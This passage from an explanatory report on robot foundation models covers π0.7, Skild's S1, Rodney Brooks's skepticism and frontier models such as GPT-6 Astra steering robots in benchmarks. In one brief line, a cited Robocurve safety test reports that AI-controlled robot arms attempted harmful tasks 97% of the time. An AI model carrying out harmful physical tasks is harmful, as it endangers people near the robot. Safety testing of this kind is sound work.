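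The operators are a reasonable comparison for a first attempt, but they would presumably have improved with an hour's practice. Still, the result suggests that companies could collect data on cheap, light robots that are easy to control, to use on industrial arms. If that works for many jobs, data from different robots starts to resemble one shared body of text. However, folding a shirt is only one job. Both robots also had two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, and transfer to a five-fingered hand would be a much bigger step.

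### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

Combining skills is harder to test, because someone has to establish that the combination is new. Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of pressing the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, but its model π0.7 could do these short tasks. The company puts the model's success rate at 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

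It attributes this partly to how it labels its data. Earlier models received a short description of each task. π0.7 also learns from labels that give the speed of each recording, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. These labels work much like RECAP's good and bad labels, and when running the model, the company always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. On folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when they had these labels, but could make it worse when they didn't.

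The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the volume. The researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied fifth did much worse on new short tasks, as Levine and Finn's side of the argument would expect.

The model couldn't complete longer tasks without help. When π0.7 was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", which Physical Intelligence calls coaching. After several coached attempts, the company used the instructions to train a second policy, which then gave π0.7 the steps without a person present. The robot did roughly as well as it had with the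 live coach. Nobody had to teleoperate it, so coaching takes much less work than recording demonstrations. The robot was following unfamiliar instructions, though, and didn't work out for itself how to use the air fryer.

After a long search of the training data for air fryers, the company found two recordings in which a robot closed one, plus material from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm. It describes these as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions this, because the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato.

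People who test language models have the same problem, known as data contamination, when a supposedly new question turns out to be in the training text. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is too large to establish which tasks are new. It argues that this hardly matters in practice, because combining skills means remixing known ones, and users care only that the robot does the job.

That is a fair answer for someone who has bought the robot, but it is less useful for predicting what comes next. If π0.7 needs a close match somewhere in its data, developers will have to cover the many household tasks more or less one by one, whereas if it needs only the parts of a task, each new recording makes many tasks possible. We can't tell from the air fryer example which of these is right.

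Another of the company's tests gives cleaner evidence. In its data, robots that cleared tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers told π0.7 to do the opposite, it could follow the instruction, whereas earlier models struggled and tended to repeat what the robots did in the data. π0.7 could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the researchers had collected data only for the other direction, but it needed the subgoal images to succeed. In both cases, copying the nearest examples in the data would have made the robot fail, though the actions themselves were still simple and familiar.

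### One video as a prompt

In August 2026 the American start-up Skild AI introduced S1, a robot foundation model that takes instructions from video. *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) reports that the company has raised nearly $1.7 billion. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Wessling that "you just add a video of a human doing something in the prompt" and the robot can follow it.

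This is a form of **in-context learning**, in which a model picks up a task from an example in its prompt while its weights stay the same. A language model does this when someone pastes in two correctly formatted invoices and asks for a third. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* argues that this ability separates today's language models from research prototypes like GPT-2, and that it is what robots have been missing.

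To train S1, Skild shows the model a demonstration and has it predict a robot's actions on the same task, often in a different room or with a different body. Copying the movements doesn't work because the positions don't match, so the model has to learn what the demonstrator was trying to do. Skild then tested it on four tasks absent from its training data, some of which took up to ten minutes: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making filter coffee and assembling a kit. The robot started potting the plant on its own 11 minutes after someone began recording a first-person video of the task. When a video showed a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, it used the cup.

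Skild also trained a comparison model with the same data, computing power and architecture, but it took its instructions in words. With 100,000 hours of training data, S1 completed 66% of steps on new tasks and the comparison model completed 9%. Skild reported these figures from its own private tests.

Skild's 66% is for a far easier test than Helix 2.5's 56%. Figure counted whole tasks and failed any attempt in which a person had to step in, whereas Skild counted single steps, and a person put things right after a failed step so that the robot could try the next. If every step had an independent 66% chance of success, a robot working alone would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time (0.66¹⁰). The real figure may well be higher, because S1 often tries again after a mistake and some tasks are easier than others. But the 66% alone is not evidence that S1 can usually finish a long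 new task without help.

The gap between 66% and 9% also needs care, because the comparison model was one that Skild built for the experiment, not a competitor's product, and it received much less information. A video shows how to hold a spatula and when to turn it, which the words "flip the pancake" do not. The experiment shows that a demonstration is a far better prompt than an instruction for an unfamiliar task. Testing the word-prompted model with coaching would have been interesting, since coaching made such a difference to π0.7.

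In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, Skild fine-tuned the word-prompted model on demonstrations of the new tasks and found that it needed about 380 to match what S1 did after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86%, well above S1. A video is therefore a very quick way to start, but collecting many demonstrations is still better for a robot that will do one job all day.

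### What the comparison with language models leaves out

The companies building these robots mostly describe an earlier stage than Huang does. Skild writes that robotics has been "stuck in the BERT era" and presents S1 as the start of the move to something like GPT-3, the 2020 model that made prompting popular. Physical Intelligence describes the "first signs" of skills combining. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved. GPT-2, from 2019, is probably the closest match to the results so far. It could write a convincing paragraph on a subject nobody had trained it for, but not reliably.

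ChatGPT came a little under four years after GPT-2. There is no good reason to expect robots to follow the same timetable, because people had already written the text that language models needed for other purposes. Robot companies have to produce most of their data and then check it. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection. Figure uses videos to get around this problem, which makes Helix 2.5 the most similar of these models to language models in how it gets its data, although people still have to record the videos on purpose. Whether more data will keep improving the models at this rate is a separate question.

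The purpose of pretraining is also somewhat uncertain. Skild cites research in which policies trained from scratch matched the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model once there was enough data on the task. It concludes that the main purpose of pretraining, perhaps the only one, is to let robots learn new tasks from a few examples. That fits Figure's result, where pretraining made an enormous difference in homes that the task data didn't cover. Pretraining therefore beats task-by-task engineering mainly where the task or the place keeps changing, and a factory that will weld the same joint for five years gains little from a robot that can do other tasks.

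Mistakes are also harder to fix in robotics. A person who gets a poor paragraph from a chatbot can ask for another with almost no effort, which is why early language models were useful long before they were reliable. A robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake by trying again. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that getting a VLA to succeed at a task some of the time is relatively easy, but making it succeed reliably is quite hard. Success rates of 60–80% on new tasks are remarkable research results, but failures at that rate are much harder to tolerate in a robot than in a language model.

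ChatGPT's breakthrough was that anyone with a web browser could give it a task its developers had never thought of and often get a usable answer. No robot in these tests has reached that point. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets outside developers run its latest models on their own robots, which is a step towards general use. But the company invites them to upload their data and fine-tune the models first, much as developers once did with BERT.

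## The view that useful general-purpose robots are still far off

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs as well as people do, and more cheaply, within decades. Brooks started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. He also founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and another that sold factories thousands of humanoids with arms but no legs. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a little less pessimistic. He says in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that robot surgeons and butlers won't arrive within ten years.

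Both men have companies that make simpler robots. Brooks's Robust AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Their companies compete with humanoid makers for investors' money, so both men have an interest in this argument, just as Huang and Levine have in the opposite one. They also know from experience what it takes to keep a robot working for a customer.

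### Touch

Brooks's main argument is that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. He points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. In the other, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, but she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

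A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. A camera gets much less of this information, because a hand holding a glass gently looks almost the same as one about to crush it.

Brooks doubts that neural networks can learn dexterity from large amounts of data in the way they learned to handle speech, images and text. People already had good ways to record those three. Speech recognition, for example, uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed when they worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent standard way to capture, store and play back touch. Brooks therefore thinks Figure and Tesla, which were both betting on videos of people's hands, were collecting the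 wrong data.

He thinks they are also trying to learn the wrong thing. A policy maps what the robot senses now to what it does next, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. Some newer systems do have something like a plan. Hi Robot's high-level model breaks a job into steps, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. These additions help with planning but don't add a sense of touch.

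### Doing without touch, or recording it

Evidence against Brooks soon came from some of the fifteen everyday tasks that he had cited to show how far robots had to go. His colleague Benjie Holson had proposed the tasks as a "humanoid Olympics". Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, and he chose tasks that he expected current methods to fail at. He thought spreading peanut butter would need force feedback, and turning a key or inverting a sock would need a hand with many fingers. About three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots had done these tasks with cameras and two-fingered grippers, though far from reliably. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson conceding that he was "wrong on all those counts".

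Cameras can partly replace touch because contact often has visible effects. Bread dents under a knife, cloth stretches, and a key stops moving when it hits the edge of the lock. Training on the robot's own failures, as in RECAP, can also teach a policy to recognize a bad grip by sight. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a two-armed robot with simple grippers that Russ Tedrake's team trained to core and slice apples. It adjusted to apples of different sizes and firmness, and as the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

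This works only when the robot can see a difference. If two situations look the same but feel different, a policy that relies on cameras can't tell them apart until something goes wrong. Brooks gives the example of finding the right object by feel in the inside pocket of a bag, and says many factory workers do this sort of thing all the time. He was answering a reader who had mentioned a woman with a job who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks said that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

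In Figure's test in 30 homes, Helix 2.5 did fairly well after learning mainly from the kind of video that Brooks had called the wrong data. The test doesn't settle the debate, because the chores required little sense of touch. Holson had already listed towel folding among the jobs that robots can do by sight with a precision of 1–3 centimetres, roughly as precise as Figure's rules required. Jobs that involve sudden forces still seem harder. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails.

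Researchers are also finding ways to record touch. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, whose sensors record each contact. The wearer also feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks himself describes this as a step beyond visual data. Daniela Rus's laboratory, also at MIT, has volunteers cook while sensors record their fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze.

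Touch can be at least partly recorded, but somebody has to wear the equipment for every hour of data, and there is no archive of past recordings. Brooks's argument is much stronger against video alone than against learning in general. When a reader suggested other sensors, Brooks said he had no objection to them. He was claiming only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough.

Better data would not solve the problem of building a good robot hand. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that two-fingered grippers, which date from the 1960s, remain the most common robot hand. He reports good progress with suction cups, which bend to fit whatever they pick up. If that pattern continues, the most useful robots may have specialised hands for parcels, fruit or clothing, and no single machine will do everything.

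### Goldberg's two camps

Goldberg sees robotics dividing into two camps. He says most roboticists still believe in "good old-fashioned engineering", which relies on physics, mathematics and explicit models of the robot's surroundings. The other camp, which has a lot of money and many of the younger researchers, believes that enough data will make those tools unnecessary.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) accepts that models trained end to end, from camera images straight to movement, will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He doubts that it will happen soon, because a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, and nothing close to that amount exists for robots. He proposes selling robots that are useful now and having them collect data while they work. But customers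 only buy reliable robots, and he thinks conventional engineering is the best way to make them reliable.

In conventional engineering, each part of the job has its own module. One module might find a parcel in the camera image, another calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper to it, and another plan a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module without changing the others. They can use a neural network only for the parts that equations handle badly, such as choosing where to grip a crumpled bag.

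Goldberg says that both Ambi and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, combine learning and engineering like this. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Ambi has used the data to improve the sorting and to start on stacking parcels, quite a different skill.

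It is less clear that this leads to a general-purpose robot. Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.7 suggested that varied data matters, and parcel sorting is not very varied. Twenty-two years of sorting parcels might teach a robot almost nothing about clearing a table. Goldberg's plan needs a series of paying jobs, each similar enough to the last, that eventually leads to kitchen work, and going from sorting parcels to stacking them is one step in that series.

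The two camps debated at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out their arguments. Rus, arguing for data, said that first-principles models can't capture jobs like folding laundry. This is a serious problem for conventional engineering in homes, which are full of soft and crumpled things. Leslie Kaelbling, for the other side, warned that systems without models may work "until they suddenly don't". Even Tedrake, who also argued for data, said that solving robotics may take decades and will probably need both approaches.

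### From the autobahn to San Francisco

Even if a laboratory built an excellent general-purpose robot tomorrow, Brooks thinks it would take decades to become common. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, uses self-driving cars as his example:

- In 1987 he attended a talk by Ernst Dickmanns that showed a self-driving car on a motorway outside Munich.
- In 2007 the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles, persuaded many people that such cars could be practical.
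- In 2012 he rode along a Californian highway in a car from the Google project that became Waymo.
- In 2025 Waymo was operating in five US cities.
- By the summer of 2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, which is still a tiny share of the city's traffic.

Nearly 40 years passed between the talk and a service in a handful of cities. Brooks says that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer, since someone also has to build the factories, supply chains and customer support. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

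Brooks also rejects the idea that robots will fall in price as computers did. Engineers halved the current in a digital circuit about 22 times, a factor of about 4 million, and 1s and 0s remained distinguishable. But a robot has to lift the same plate however advanced it is. He guesses that robots could become at most about four times smaller, and therefore four times cheaper.

Safety could delay general-purpose robots further. Today's humanoids use powerful motors to keep their balance, and when one falls, its metal legs can thrash about. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks. A comment on his essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely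 work beside people "conservative", but Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

The best reply to the argument from history is that robots can improve after they are sold. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped to ask remote staff for confirmation. The staff couldn't keep up, and the cars blocked junctions. Brooks reasonably takes this as proof of how much human help the cars need. But Waymo then announced an update that would let its whole fleet deal with such outages more decisively, whereas nobody can retrain every taxi driver in a city at once. A better policy could similarly reach every robot of the same model overnight, although it couldn't add touch sensors or bigger batteries.

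Self-driving cars may also be an unusually slow case, because a mistake at speed can kill someone, while a robot that folds towels badly does little harm. Brooks's own cleaning robots show that simple, cheap machines can reach tens of millions of homes. He also admits that he was surprised by the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches rose 38% a year for eight years. But even at that rate, tenfold growth takes about seven years, and humanoids are starting from very small numbers.

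### Why people expect so much

Brooks argues in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that the enthusiasm for both technologies has the same cause. When people see an AI system do one thing well, they assume it can do everything that a person with that skill could do. They conclude that a chatbot that writes fluently can do any office job, and that a humanoid with arms and legs can do any manual job. He adds that start-ups in both fields have reached valuations in the billions before shipping a product.

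The chatbot half of Brooks's argument has aged badly. He wrote that language models can't reason and can only predict likely next words, but Physical Intelligence points out that they can now solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who saw fluent text and expected more to follow were at least partly right, and people who expect more from humanoid robots could be too. A human shape is weaker evidence of ability than fluent text, though, because it is a design choice rather than something the robot does.

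### How demonstration videos mislead

Most people know these robots only from short videos, which can make a robot look much more capable than it is without showing anything false.

The scene may be rehearsed. Brooks uses the phrase "humanoid robot theater" for dances and somersaults that a robot has practised on exactly that floor, and for "homes" that are film sets with wide walkways and no people. One of his early examples is a 2019 film by a US carmaker and a humanoid company, in which a robot gets out of a van and carries a package to a front door. The route had a wide pavement, one electric scooter to avoid and three steps to climb. Seven years later, Brooks had still not seen a plausible demonstration of a robot that could do this job.

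A person may be controlling the robot in a demonstration. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk acknowledged in a follow-up post that Optimus couldn't yet do this autonomously. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid companies' videos showed robots handling objects autonomously, but that all their live demonstrations of this were teleoperated.

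Editing can also hide how slow or unreliable a robot is. At four times normal speed, a shirt that took four minutes to fold seems to take one. A company can also film many attempts and publish the best. If a robot succeeds only 20% of the time, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the video of that success looks the same as one from a robot that never fails. Between attempts, someone may put the shirt back where it started, so the robot never has to deal with the mess it made, whereas in a home the owner would have to put the shirt back.

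A single uncut take at normal speed is better evidence than a polished montage, and the results of every attempt are better still. Figure's test in 30 homes is much more informative than a video of a robot making one bed well, because it reported failures as well as successes.

### How Brooks's predictions have fared

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen. These are the ones most relevant to robots, with the outcomes according to Brooks:

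| Prediction | Not before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" by the start of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Five cities at the end of 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot taking a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | None by mid-2026 |
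| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | None by the start of 2026 |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one such task by mid-2026 |

The dates for the two laboratory demonstrations have arrived, and both predictions held. Brooks has already declared his two predictions for 2028 correct, because he sees no chance of either event happening in time. He says he was slightly too optimistic overall.

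Brooks's record is good, but his predictions are fairly safe. A prediction that a robot will arrive "not before 2028" fails only if progress is faster than expected, and it comes true even if the robot never arrives. His predictions still have some value because many executives were promising the opposite. He collected 20 of the executives' predictions about self-driving cars from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

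He also grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. He doesn't accept that Waymo proved him wrong about taxis, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop where he wants. Yet in mid-2026 he decided that services with remote helpers would count towards his 50-city prediction. By that standard, his 2032 prediction about taxis looks wrong by about eight years. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are deep neural networks.

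His main prediction about robot hands is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it may improve markedly by then. He hasn't said how he would measure this, so he and his critics may well disagree about whether he was right, as they do about Waymo.

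## The view that general-purpose AI models will come to control robots

Brooks expects general-purpose robots to spread slowly, partly because companies have to build and sell so many new machines. Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, thinks AI could soon make existing robots more capable through software alone. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he notes that models like Claude already use calculators, web search and computers as tools, and argues that they could use robots the same way. A robot would send its camera images and other sensor readings over the internet to a **frontier model**, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which would send back commands.

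Most robots today run their AI on board, and engineers do a lot of work to customise it for each kind of machine. A frontier model runs in the cloud and isn't specific to any robot. Isola suggests it might control a car as easily as a factory arm. A robot would need only a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors, though hackers might exploit the same access.

Isola says robots controlled by frontier models still perform far worse than those with dedicated systems. But he argues that a modest ability could spread very quickly if engineers don't have to adapt each machine.

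The argument is strongest for robots that already have cameras. Without a sensor, the FANUC welding arm would still miss a car frame that had moved, whatever model controlled it.

Researchers used to object that language models were too slow to control robots, had a poor sense of space and didn't understand cause and effect well enough. Isola thinks newer models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, are starting to overcome these problems.

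### Why new language models made little difference to robots

In contrast to Isola's essay, *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published three weeks earlier by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that progress in robotics has been only weakly tied to progress in frontier models. VLAs build on models of images and text, but usually small ones like π0's. Even the one in Figure's Helix has only 7 billion parameters. Once such a model can reliably tell a fork from a napkin, a more capable one doesn't help the robot pick up the fork.

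The essay's author, who publishes on Substack as ameliakmichael, thinks this could change abruptly. Frontier models might become good enough to control robots themselves, most likely by making the high-level decisions and leaving moment-to-moment movement to smaller policies. They might also help researchers train much better policies. Simulators reproduce friction badly, so developers still need real-world data to teach robots delicate work. A sufficiently advanced model might, for example, build simulations accurate enough to replace most of that data, or work out from ordinary videos what a robot should do.

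If that happened, robots could improve soon after the release of a single frontier model, and forecasts based on how fast companies collect robot data would underestimate progress. But ameliakmichael doesn't assume it will happen. Coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but have not dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean data from real robots is hard to replace. Ordinary VLA training may also produce human-level skill before frontier models make much difference.

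### What the model is asked to do

Frontier models can control a robot at several levels, and they need to know much more about movement at some than at others.

The least demanding role for a general-purpose model is choosing a robot's subtasks. The newsletter Understanding Robots, in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of SayCan, a Google system from 2022. When asked to deal with a spill, its language model could determine that the robot should get a rag and then go to the spill. The model also had enough general knowledge to avoid using a placemat as a rag. Separate software had to produce the movements.

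A model can also write control code, such as a program that finds the fork in a camera image, calculates where the gripper should go, moves it there and closes it. The program then runs at full speed without waiting for the model. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes one such system, CaP-Agent0, which matched or beat code written by people on four of seven tasks. It also did about as well as π0.5 on part of LIBERO-PRO, the test with moved objects, though π0.5 is not very good at it.

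Calling a trained policy gives the model closer control than choosing subtasks. The model might set a walking policy's forward speed or instruct a VLA to pick up the fork, then monitor the camera images and intervene if something goes wrong. The policy controls balance or grip.

Finally, a model can command the movement directly. On a robot arm, it usually gives the next position of the gripper, which ordinary software converts into joint angles. On a legged robot, it can set the force of every motor many times a second.

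### How the same models did at each level

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July, compared these levels directly. It tested 12 models, six from Anthropic and the rest from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. The models controlled a simulated arm with seven joints, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. The study also gave them simple problems, such as balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air.

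For most combinations of model and task, the researchers ran 35 trials. They ran 200 on the arm, using kitchen tasks from LIBERO such as putting a plate on a stove. When a model was controlling a legged robot's motors, the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its next action. Those results therefore show what the models could do if they were fast enough, rather than what they could do on a real robot.

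| What the model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Commanded the arm's gripper directly | The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of attempts, and many models completed none |
| Commanded the legged robots' motors directly | Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Wrote code to control the legged robots' motors | Three Claude models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, long enough to count as stable |
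| Trained a new policy for the legged robots in four hours | GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently trained the best ones |
| Steered the four-legged robot through a trained walking policy | Mythos Preview did best, with 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Supervised a VLA on the arm | Every model did far better than with direct commands, but worse than the VLA alone |

No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor even once.

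The VLA was MolmoAct, which according to Understanding Robots succeeds 86% of the time on LIBERO alone. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the frontier model could accept, change or replace it. Older models ruined most of the VLA's work. Newer ones did better, but Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 did slightly better than MolmoAct, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, it makes sense that a VLA works better without supervision on familiar tasks and that a frontier model helps with tasks outside the VLA's training.

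Berman and colleagues also combined the results, except those from the navigation tasks, into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. On the simple problems, the newer models' first attempts were usually no better than the older models', but the newer models improved more when they tried again because they changed their approach after seeing what had gone wrong.

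### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Isola's argument depends a great deal on whether a model can connect to a machine that nobody has adapted for it. Anthropic tested this in an experiment with robot dogs.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to get its robot dog to bring back a beach ball. They started with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then had to write a program to steer the dog from a laptop, and finally had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

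The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The other team read false claims online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team's dog could fetch the ball on its own.

In a follow-up, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Claude went through the tasks three times.

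| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not complete all five |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 20 times faster than the better human team. Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 working alone had got stuck on connecting to the dog. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills during those ten months, so the improvement looks like a spillover from general progress in frontier models. The Foundation had found little spillover of this kind.

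The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the people were beginners and the tasks mostly involved programming, which language models are especially good at. The dog is also a popular product that many people have written about online. A rare factory machine with a poor manual would be a harder test of whether a model can use any robot it is given.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough. People steering the dog by hand had brought the ball back after some practice, because they could see it drifting off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later programmed the dog to fetch the ball by itself, so the dog's body and sensors were good enough for the task.

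### What changed with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 17 days after the Foundation published its essay. Within days, people were posting videos of Astra controlling robots. In one, an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth try it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Robocurve ran more systematic tests. Its two founders want to test robots independently because most developers test their own in-house, according to *Robocurve*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's backers. Robocurve gives a frontier model camera images from a real pair of robot arms, and the model outputs the positions the arms should move to. Co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Claude Fable 5 succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 5% of the time, and Astra 95% of the time.

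This is a large improvement at the level of direct commands, where Anthropic's July study had found even the best models nearly useless. But putting a block in a bowl is one of the easiest manipulation tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports results from a later Robocurve safety test with five short tasks. Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a specialised VLA, completed only 6 of 71. MolmoAct2 is a weak baseline, though, since it had completed none of 100 trials in another of Robocurve's tests.

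Astra also briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of π0.5. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did extremely well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, which the best specialised models handled better. If the set had included a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

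Frontier models have kept improving since then. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine models write code to control a simulated Unitree G1 while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. The scores include partial credit, and each model had five practice runs per task.

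All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The models were bad at grasping, and whenever one moved a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

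### Losing track of where things are

Spatial mistakes were among the most common problems in Anthropic's July study. Opus 4.6 was steering a real robot dog down a corridor using a camera image with a crosshair drawn on it. It misjudged a small bin as safely to the left of the crosshair and walked the dog straight into it. The dog's leg caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, charged at its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. No model completed a lap of the office corridors with the dog.

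Simple aids helped a lot. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a marker that it could move around the arm's camera image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the marker, the model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. On the four-legged robot, every model they tried did better when told which way the robot was facing, in degrees. Maps of depth across the whole image made little difference.

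These results suggest that the models could often work out what to do but had lost track of where things were. If so, some of the problem is cheap to fix, since many robots already have a compass or a depth sensor. But the models also had difficulty planning routes. When they had to plan all their movements from a map, without a camera, practice helped them learn a short L-shaped course. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished any trials, even after 20 practice runs.

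### How far things move during one call

The robot has to wait each time a frontier model receives an image and replies. Berman and colleagues found that a reply usually took 5–15 seconds with one or two images, and 15–60 seconds when Opus 4.6 or 4.7 reasoned at length first. On one task in Robocurve's safety test, Astra typically took 107 seconds and 15 calls, or about seven seconds per call, including the time the arms spent moving.

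π0 takes at most about 0.57 seconds to respond to a change, counting the half-second chunk of actions it has to finish first. At some ordinary speeds, this is how far things would move in the meantime:

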